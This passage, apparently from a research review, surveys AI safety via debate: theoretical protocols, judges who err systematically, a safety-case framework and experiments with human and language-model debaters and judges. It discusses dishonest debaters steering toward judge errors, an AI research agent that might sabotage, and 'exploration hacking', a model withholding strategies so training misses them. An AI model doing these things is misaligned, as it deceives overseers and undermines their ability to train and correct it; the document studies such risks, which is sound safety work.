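Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. They also believe that many important decisions rest on arguments too long or too fragile for the debaters to verify.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In the first theoretical reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have a debater write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, instead of zooming in on smaller and smaller claims. The opponent can then point to a wrong step. The paper proves that for problems this protocol covers, the debater arguing for the correct answer can always earn a larger expected payoff than its opponent, even if it has limited computing time and the opponent has exponentially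 more computing power.

In the 1,000-step example the honest debater now wins because it can check every step, but the written argument has to be long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a later paper, gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to software. Under the 2023 protocol, the AI would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues more generally that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version a person could follow is too long for the AI to produce. Debaters would then have to go back to exploring only part of the argument, which makes obfuscation a problem again.

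### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still narrows the debate to smaller claims but changes who has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can locate an error, the estimator wins.

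In the 1,000-step example, one step of the false argument is wrong and nobody knows which. An estimator can therefore give every step a probability of 99.9%, and the prover cannot show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. But an estimator could give the same probabilities to a true argument, and an honest prover could object only that each should have been 100%. The protocol cannot distinguish the two arguments, so it rejects both.

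Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for honest provers depends on an assumption they call stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly affect whether the main claim is true. An argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps is not stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% could turn a certain conclusion into a false one. A programmer who runs many tests on a piece of code has a stable argument, since no single test has to be conclusive. If an honest prover can find one stable way to break its claim into solvable parts, it can win against any estimator. Even without stability, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, and it needs not much more computing power than the prover has.

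These results support the protocol's safety more than its usefulness. Lying is not a winning strategy on average, but a true answer supported only by fragile arguments also loses. Buhl and colleagues point out that the protocol would be of little use if this happened on a large share of the questions people care about, and Barnes and Christiano's pessimism about important decisions suggests that it might. The theorem has already needed one correction, a July 2026 revision that defines stability using the probability of each claim on its own instead of conditional probabilities.

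The proof for the honest estimator also takes the prover's strategy as fixed and constructs a good reply to it. This shows that a winning strategy exists, but not that training will find one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report a gap between these guarantees and what trained debaters do.

### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

In all of these theorems, the debate ends with a question that the judge can answer. If the judge gets some of those questions wrong, a dishonest debater has a reason to steer towards them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies AI risks, discusses this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The paper starts by assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. It is hard to decide which questions to count, because a person may answer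 99% of ordinary questions correctly, but trained debaters may ask very unusual ones.

Suppose a dishonest debater can end the debate on any of 100 small questions, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly siding with it on each. If these errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the judge would err on at least one question. A dishonest debater that learns which questions the judge gets wrong would then win most of its debates, even though the judge is 99% accurate on each question.

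UK AISI proposes to let the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender then wins only with an argument that holds even if the judge is wrong on any set of questions up to that limit. UK AISI is less sure what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited. A commenter on the proposal worried that an attacker could use all its overrides on the few questions that matter to the claim, and so defeat true claims as well.

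Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), as Carro and colleagues summarise it, that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a protocol has to withstand the worst claims a debater can steer towards, whatever its average performance. They suggest that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk, but predict that adding judges will not correct a bias they all share. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments with AI judges fit that prediction. Enlarging their panels from three judges to seven brought no significant gain, and discussion among the judges helped only in diverse panels of seven. Human judges can be exploited too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they sided about 62% of the time with the debater whose arguments contained a deliberate bias.

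Judge errors may do even more damage during training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, drop the usual assumption that the debaters know in advance how the judge will rule. Their debaters start with a set of possible judges and learn from one verdict per question, without ever seeing the true answer. A mistake is a wrong answer proposed by the first debater. For any constant d above 1, they construct problems that debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but where k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. With d = 20, ten wrong verdicts in 1,000 rounds could mean something like 200 wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, ten wrong labels would add roughly ten mistakes plus a slower-growing term.

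Lechner and colleagues also find problems that debaters can never learn by competing but can learn, with a constant number of mistakes, by cooperating to get informative verdicts from the judge. Both results are about specially constructed problems, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. But they do mean that a high honest win rate with a fixed judge does not guarantee that training will lead to true answers.

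### What a safety argument needs from the number

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the equilibrium of the game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
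3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. An error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The honest debater advantage is evidence for the second claim, but an average win rate does not provide the bound. Suppose the honest side wins 75% of debates on 90 questions and 30% on ten others, for an average of 70.5%. A debater that chooses its own answers and has learned to tell the two groups apart would win more often by lying on the ten, so its error rate would be 10%. If the honest side instead won 55% of debates on each of the 100 questions, the average would be much lower, but the debater would not gain by lying on any of them. At equilibrium, a debater's error rate depends on the share of questions where the advantage is negative. The size of the advantage on other questions mainly affects how quickly and reliably training reaches equilibrium.

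An experiment with one debate per question cannot measure that share. In the first case the honest side would lose about 30 of 100 debates, but only seven of those losses would be on the ten questions where the dishonest side has the advantage. Separating those seven from the rest takes many debates on each question, or a pattern like the one in the digit game, where the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s.

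The first claim creates a different measurement problem. Buhl and colleagues worry about "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce it. A model that withheld its most persuasive false arguments would make the honest side's advantage look larger than it is. One check they suggest is to keep training one debater while freezing the other. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. They do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee against exploration hacking.

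The third and fourth claims restrict where developers could use such a system. The worst damage from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, has to be small compared with what is at stake. In the example, the agent works in an offline data centre that the developers reset about every 12 hours. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety argument of this kind yet. They call it an asymptotic guarantee, and note that Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it an "incentives" argument.

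Google DeepMind's alignment team has a more limited aim for debate in its 2026 mathematics experiment. Kenton and colleagues present debate as a way to make models less likely to win rewards by fooling an AI judge, and as a possible route to more accurate supervision on tasks without clear answers. To do this, debate has to reward correct answers more reliably than a judge assessing one model alone would, which an experiment can test directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has a similarly limited aim. It tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of correctness, and describes this as a narrower prerequisite of Buhl and colleagues' safety case.

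## Experiments with human debaters and human judges

The theorems do not determine how large the honest side's advantage is, so experiments have to measure it. In the first experiments on realistic reading questions, human debaters wrote the arguments for human judges, and debate did not help.

### Short debates about stories the judge could skim

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. An argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story. They saw only the story on some questions, the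 story and quotations on others, and the story, quotations and arguments on the rest.

Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations, even though writers defending the wrong answer had chosen about half of the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they could not rebut them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this was the problem by paying professional writers to rebut the earlier arguments. One question asked for the main concern of an alien ship. The wrong answer involved bounty hunters, and the rebuttal pointed out that the story never mentions any. The writer defending the wrong answer replied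 that the ship's masters were "likely bounty hunters from context clues". Writers earned a larger bonus for winning with a wrong answer, because the researchers expected that to be harder.

Sixteen judges, the best performers in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. After reading both rounds of debate, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% when they saw only the story and the quotations. The differences were not statistically significant, and debate still gave no benefit when the researchers rewarded abstaining more generously.

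The honest side won about 78% of these debates, excluding abstentions, but judges who saw no arguments picked the correct answer about 81% of the time. Both 2022 studies therefore measure how much the arguments improved judges' accuracy, and they found no improvement. They can't isolate an advantage for truth, because the judges could read the story and reach the right answer without the arguments.

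### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues removed the judge's access to the story and recruited better debaters. Of their 19 participants, twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. Everyone both debated and judged, but no one judged a debate about a story they had read as a debater. The researchers used only questions that every QuALITY reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and dropped those answerable from a sentence or two of the story.

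The two debaters wrote their openings simultaneously and then took turns. Each speech could have 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotation. Between rounds the judge asked questions, stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to go on. Judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average of

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

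A debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. The scoring rewarded the judge for honest probabilities and for stopping when another round would add little. Debaters lost no points for length, so one who expected to lose had no reason to finish quickly with a weak argument.

Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates. Because the experimenters assigned the sides and nearly all judges started with close to 50% confidence in each answer, this figure gives both the gain in judge accuracy and the honest side's advantage. Accuracy rose by about 34 percentage points, and the honest side's win rate was 68 points higher than the dishonest side's, a lead of about 288 on the usual Elo scale. The researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, since the debaters themselves thought that some of the official answers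 were arguable or wrong.

In 96 consultancies, where one person argued for an assigned answer unopposed, judges were right 74% of the time. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, judges must have believed honest ones about 88% of the time, roughly 48 percentage points more often than dishonest ones. Adding an opponent widened this gap by about 20 points. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story.

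The honest side's advantage in these debates is far too large to be chance. The comparison with consultancy is much less secure (p = 0.04). Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers only devised consultancy in June, when the mix of participants had changed. Adjusting for who was judging gave a p-value of 0.0487, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why debate helped in their experiment but not in 2022. Their debates could always continue for another round, so a debater could never count on having the last word. Judges could ask questions, and they could not skim the story. The experiment changed all three at once, along with the debaters, so it can't separate their effects. Hiding the story would by itself explain much of the gain, though, since a judge who starts at 50% has far more room to improve than one who starts at 81%.

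### What the mistakes imply about skill

The researchers read all 24 human debates that judges got wrong to find out why. In 11 (46%), the honest debater could have used the evidence in the story better. In nine, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest side. In eight, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. In two, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. Several debates had more than one of these problems.

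If the honest debaters had won all 11 debates in which they missed evidence, their win rate would have been 92%, almost exactly the estimated ceiling. This suggests that more skilled honest debaters could have a considerably larger advantage.

Dishonest debaters can improve too, and the error analysis covers only the debates that the honest side lost, so it can't be used to determine which side would gain more. In the other 130, the dishonest debater may have overlooked a better lie. Michael and colleagues say such failures are hard to identify, since the reader has to invent the better lie and then guess whether the honest side could have answered it. They acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have given up too easily or missed strategies that would defeat debate altogether. Obfuscated arguments, for example, caused little trouble in these debates, perhaps because debaters could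 usually settle a dispute with a quotation.

Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant, with human judges. The judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. With skilled people in place of GPT-4, accuracy was six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy. They take this as evidence that greater skill makes debate work better and consultancy work worse.

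Comparing only two kinds of debater, humans and GPT-4, gives limited evidence about the effect of debating skill. The difference between the human and GPT-4 debates was not statistically significant, and GPT-4 had weaknesses that have little to do with general skill. Over a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. The researchers suggest that its training to be helpful and honest may be partly responsible. Language models soon improved as debaters, and human judges in Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiment reached 88% accuracy on similar questions.

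### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges won't have strong views about a story they have never read, but supervisors of real AI systems will often have views about the question, and the honest debater may have to argue against those views.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. These judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In each session, a judge gave an initial verdict and confidence level, questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite verdicts or a single GPT-4o consultant, and then gave a final verdict. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

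Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, a gain of about seven points, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The honest side won 70.1% of the debates, but it would have won about 63% even if the debates had changed nobody's mind.

The abstract gives the benefit to judges with mainstream views as 15.2%, but this is the gap between their final accuracy with debate and with consultancy. Debate raised these judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by about 7.5. Sceptical judges gained 7.0 points from debate and 5.0 from consultancy.

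Consultancy left judges slightly less accurate overall than they would have been with no consultant, even though truthful consultants were more persuasive than lying ones. From the counts that Rahman and colleagues report, judges ended up agreeing with truthful consultants about 84% of the time and with lying ones about 63% of the time, a 21-point advantage for truth.

The two groups' views made little difference to their initial accuracy, which was 64.2% for mainstream judges and 62.0% for sceptics. Many of the claims were too specific for a general outlook to settle. Someone who believes in masks, for instance, may still wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Judges' confidence better predicted whether they would resist changing their minds. Among judges who began with a wrong verdict, 61.5% of those with low confidence corrected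 it after a debate, but only a third of those with high confidence did.

Carro and colleagues tied the judge's beliefs more closely to the question in their 2026 study. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, one saying that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market, and the other that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Each debater's arguments had to be consistent with the matching general statement. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, and each participant judged only one session.

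In the basic debate experiment, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) picked the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards. This gain is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the honest side's win rate is weaker evidence of an honest advantage, since a fair coin would come up heads 53 or more times in 92 tosses about 9% of the time. In consultancy, the number who picked the true statement fell from 41 of 80 to 39, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

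The win rate also depended heavily on the judges' general beliefs. The honest debater won 70% of the time with the 47 judges who held the true general belief, but 44% with the 45 who held the false one. That 44% was a big improvement on the 20% of the second group who had picked the true statement at the start, but an AI rewarded by these judges would still do better by lying.

In another experiment, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, which is not a significant change. In a third, groups of two to four people discussed the debate after reading it. The discussion raised their confidence but left their accuracy at about 62%. Combining people's separate answers worked better. When the researchers sorted individual judges into groups of three and weighted their votes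 by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after.

### Fewer people misled

The table also gives the share of judges who switched answers, separately for those who began with the wrong answer and those who began with the right one.

| Judges and protocol | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, debate | 43% | 13% |
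| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate's benefit over consultancy was that far fewer judges gave up a correct answer. It corrected mistaken judges no more often. Among the sceptics in Rahman and colleagues' study, however, the pattern of switching did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

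An opponent weakens true arguments as well as false ones. Among the mainstream judges, a truthful consultant with no opponent persuaded 78% of those who started out wrong, and a lying one persuaded 61% of those who started out right. When both sides argued, these figures fell to 43% and 13%. Lies lost much more of their force than true arguments did, and that difference is the honest debater advantage in these experiments. Protection from lies is worth more than correction to a supervisor who is already right most of the time. A supervisor who is mostly wrong would do better with a single truthful adviser, if there were a way to know that the adviser was truthful.

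### Language models judging the same kind of debate

Both studies also used language models as judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew those details. GPT-4o judges without a persona were right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results from their model judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate, rising from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not change significantly. These judges sided with the honest debater in 79% to 96% of debates, a much larger advantage than human judges gave it, but they mostly knew the answers before reading the debates. Small models did badly, with Gemma-3-4B falling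 from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right in 67.7% of debates when the true argument came first and in 27.3% when the false one did.

The researchers had to instruct the model judges to hold a mistaken belief. Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold the false general belief, picked the true specific statement 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards. Under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told each judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so these results may partly reflect how a model resolves conflicting instructions rather than how persuasive the debaters were.

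The researchers then put copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with opposite assigned beliefs on the same panel and had them discuss the debate. In panels of three, judges in the minority who held the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those who held the wrong answer adopted the correct one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that this result could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

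It is weak evidence for that. The gap between the two kinds of minority judge was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. It also reversed in panels that mixed several models and personas, where 11.1% abandoned the correct answer and 27.8% adopted it in groups of seven. The persuaders are also other judges, who are in the majority and get no reward for winning. The experiment measures conformity among copies of one model, which is a good reason not to fill a panel with them, but it does not measure the honest debater's advantage.

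### Judges who know what the AI thinks

In all these experiments, the judge had no reason to think that either side was the AI's own view. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that supervisors will often know or guess what the AI believes, and may trust it. They agree that debate needs truthful arguments to have a systematic advantage with the judge, and see human biases as a major reason to doubt that they will.

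Recchia and colleagues first re-examined a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model could alone. On the factual questions, people who had exchanged fewer messages with the model were right more often. Recchia's team thinks many participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises scores even if people can't catch the model's errors, and it stops working as oversight once the model knows more than the person about everything.

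In their own preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read a one-turn debate in which the model argued for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who only chatted with it 69%, and people who also read the debates 73%. The experiment measured accuracy, not an advantage for truth. As in the 2022 experiments, a debate without rebuttals did not make people more accurate than the obvious alternative, which here was to accept the model's answer.

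The main study tested lists of guiding questions instead of debates. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time.

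Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many took their failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant, who had accepted a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". On the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested lines of research were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

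A capable opponent in a debate would have a reason to find that missing information and show it to the judge, so these results aren't direct evidence against debate. They do affect how to interpret win rates in open debate. A judge who can tell which side is defending the model's own answer, and always picks that side, would give the honest debater the win in 75% of debates with a model like this GPT-4, whatever either side said. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing oversight methods with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for its own choice of answer. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a frontier model.

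## Tournaments between language models

Skilled human debaters are scarce, and an experimenter can't easily make them more or less skilled, so the human experiments gave little evidence on whether the honest debater wins more or less often as debaters improve. With language models, an experimenter can run thousands of debates, make a debater more persuasive in steps, and have it argue both sides of every question. In 2024, Khan and colleagues did this on hidden-text questions and found an honest debater advantage that grew as debaters became more persuasive. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested nine kinds of task and also found an honest advantage for every debater, but as debaters improved, it grew only slightly on some tasks and showed no clear trend on others.

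### Twenty debaters

Khan and colleagues built their 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The debaters argued about QuALITY stories that the judge, usually GPT-4-Turbo, could not read. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Debaters planned each argument in a private scratchpad. The researchers instructed them to give the judge context in the first round, attack the opponent's argument in the second, and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third.

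Sixteen of the 20 debaters used methods for improving their arguments, none of which relied on the answer key. A best-of-16 debater wrote 16 versions of each argument. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, then estimated how likely a judge would be to accept each version against an opponent that only asserted its own answer was right, and the debater used the version with the highest score. In the other method, critique-and-refinement, a model that could read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, a second model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the draft.

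Both methods made debaters more persuasive. A best-of-16 GPT-3.5 beat plain GPT-3.5 in 77% of debates, and Claude 2.1 using both methods together beat plain GPT-4-Turbo in 55%. But the underlying model mattered more than the method. A best-of-8 GPT-3.5 won only 18% of its debates against a best-of-32 GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo also gained little from more than 8 samples, as the versions with 8, 16 and 32 samples each won between 49% and 51% of their debates against one another.

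Debaters earned higher ratings when they defended correct answers than when they defended incorrect ones, and this gap widened as the aggregate rating rose. Choosing arguments purely for their effect on the judge therefore helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge was right more often when the debaters had higher ratings. With best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo debaters, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it guessed without a debate. A 76% win rate for the honest side corresponds to an advantage of about 200 rating points. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story.

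Fourteen of the 20 debaters were versions of two models, so the trend rests on fewer than 20 independent cases. But differences between model families don't explain all of it, because accuracy also rose as the researchers increased the number of samples. They call the result weak evidence for Irving and colleagues' prediction that optimal play brings out the truth.

### A lone consultant

When GPT-4-Turbo acted as a consultant, with the same best-of-16 selection but no opponent, the judge was right only 54% of the time. The judge accepted the consultant's answer only 8 percentage points more often when it was true than when it was false. In the debates, the honest side won 52 percentage points more often than the dishonest side.

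More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Best-of-N selection improved lying consultants more than truthful ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that honesty training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones, so the lying consultants had more room to improve.

Part of this decline follows from arithmetic. Let w be a consultant's win rate over both assignments, and t the share of truthful consultants that the judge believes. Then

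judge accuracy = t + 1/2 − w

Since t cannot exceed 1, accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − w. A consultant who wins 80% of the time limits the judge to 70% accuracy, and one who always wins limits the judge to 50%. Consultancy therefore fails with any judge if the consultant is persuasive enough. Debates between copies of one model have no such limit, because each win for one copy is a loss for the other. Accuracy in these debates could have risen or fallen as the debaters became more skilled, so its rise is more informative than the consultancy trend.

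### Human judges

Khan and colleagues also paid people to judge. They trained 30 and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and wrote the best explanations. They did not select for accuracy because that would have required the answer key. In the main test, these judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions about stories they had never read, with best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant.

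| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People beat the model judge under every protocol. They believed truthful consultants about 56 percentage points more often than lying ones, and the honest side won the debates they judged by 76 points. People without help scored 60% on a separate set of 24 questions, which suggests that some answers were guessable. That would account for a small part of the 76-point margin.

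Some judges read a finished transcript, while others could question the AI after each round. Debate beat consultancy in both settings (p = 0.001 with finished transcripts and p = 0.048 with questions). Judges' questions made no difference to accuracy in debate. This counts against one of the explanations Michael and colleagues gave for their earlier success, which was that their judges could ask questions.

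In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to obtain the crucial evidence from a lying consultant. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support their answers and avoided the ones that refuted them. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In debates with finished transcripts, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and right on 94% of those. Combining up to six judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%. Each judge read a newly generated debate, so combining verdicts may have corrected the honest debater's mistakes as well as the judges', and the researchers could not tell which mattered more.

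### The same debates before weaker judges

Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 also judged the tournament debates. Under all three judges, the best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo ranked at the top and most versions of GPT-3.5 at the bottom, but win rates differed less under the weaker judges. For example, best-of-8 GPT-3.5 won 18% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 25% when Claude 2.1 judged, and 30% when GPT-3.5 judged.

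GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debating skill, but all three judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. GPT-4-Turbo had helped to choose the arguments, so the debaters might have learned to appeal only to its preferences. The gains for Claude and GPT-3.5 are some evidence against this kind of overfitting.

The results did depend on which model selected the arguments. When Khan and colleagues repeated the selection using a version of GPT-4 without the usual chat training, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate, and its accuracy depended less on the debaters' skill. The honest advantage grew most clearly when the same model selected the arguments and judged the debates.

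Longer debates did not improve accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo was about as accurate after six rounds as after one or two, and GPT-3.5 became markedly less accurate after the second. The researchers still chose three rounds to give debaters time to criticise each other and reply.

### How much the verified quotations matter

To measure how much the verified quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo debates in which the debaters could present only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Parrish and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when people did no better with written arguments than with quotations alone.

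The judge also needed new instructions before it took the quotation checks into account. In a test on 150 questions, the researchers marked one side's genuine quotations as unverified. Under the original instructions, this hardly affected the judge's accuracy, which means it gave unverified quotations about as much weight as verified ones. Under the rewritten instructions, accuracy dropped when the honest side's quotations were marked unverified and stayed high when the dishonest side's were.

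Kenton and colleagues conclude from these results that verification may have contributed more to the judge's accuracy than argument did. They doubt that people supervising a superhuman AI would have a comparable tool. They also point out that if extra rounds don't help, debaters on QuALITY may gain little from exposing flaws in an opponent's case, which is supposed to be a strength of debate.

Debate worked on QuALITY, the source of Khan and colleagues' main result, but they chose that task after debate had failed on several without a hidden text. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best ordinary prompting method on nine of ten benchmarks. Claude 2 was no more accurate when it judged debates between copies of GPT-4. On very hard science questions, the debaters did not know enough to make a persuasive case.

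### Nine tasks

Three of the nine tasks in the DeepMind study hid a text from the judge. One used QuALITY, another asked yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third asked graduate-level science questions for which only the debaters saw an expert's explanation. Five tasks had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic, and the same science questions without the explanation. The ninth asked college-level questions about images. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions per task and made about five million calls to language models.

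In the main experiment, copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, choosing each argument from four drafts. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The table compares the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when they answered alone.

| Judge | Hidden text | No hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
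| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge that could read images, and debate made no significant difference to its accuracy on them. For the tasks without a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and had little to learn from them. Debate gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro little or no benefit. Judges did better when they could read the hidden text themselves than when they had a debate.

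Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. This extended Khan and colleagues' result to new subjects, although consultancy is a weak baseline.

Debates worked as well with one round as with three, and with a single draft as with four. Showing judges worked examples did not help, and asking them to reason step by step before the verdict often made them less accurate. The researchers suspect that the weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. They also suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to these models, whose training favours answering questions directly, and suggest training judges for the task.

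### When the model chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues also compared open debate with open consultancy by selecting the sessions in which Gemini 1.5 Pro defended the answer it would have given anyway.

When a consultant argued for its chosen answer unopposed, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. When an opponent argued against it, judges were somewhat less likely to accept right answers and much less likely to accept wrong ones. Debate therefore gave the model a much stronger incentive to choose the right answer.

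Overall accuracy didn't show this benefit. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. Most of the chosen answers were right, so judges could score well by agreeing with them.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a model picks the right answer 88% of the time. With consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, and is correct 80% of the time. With debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 76%. But the model now wins 30 percentage points more often when it is right than when it is wrong, whereas with consultancy it won equally often either way. Debate therefore gives the better training signal, even though its judge makes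 more mistakes.

### A tournament of opening arguments

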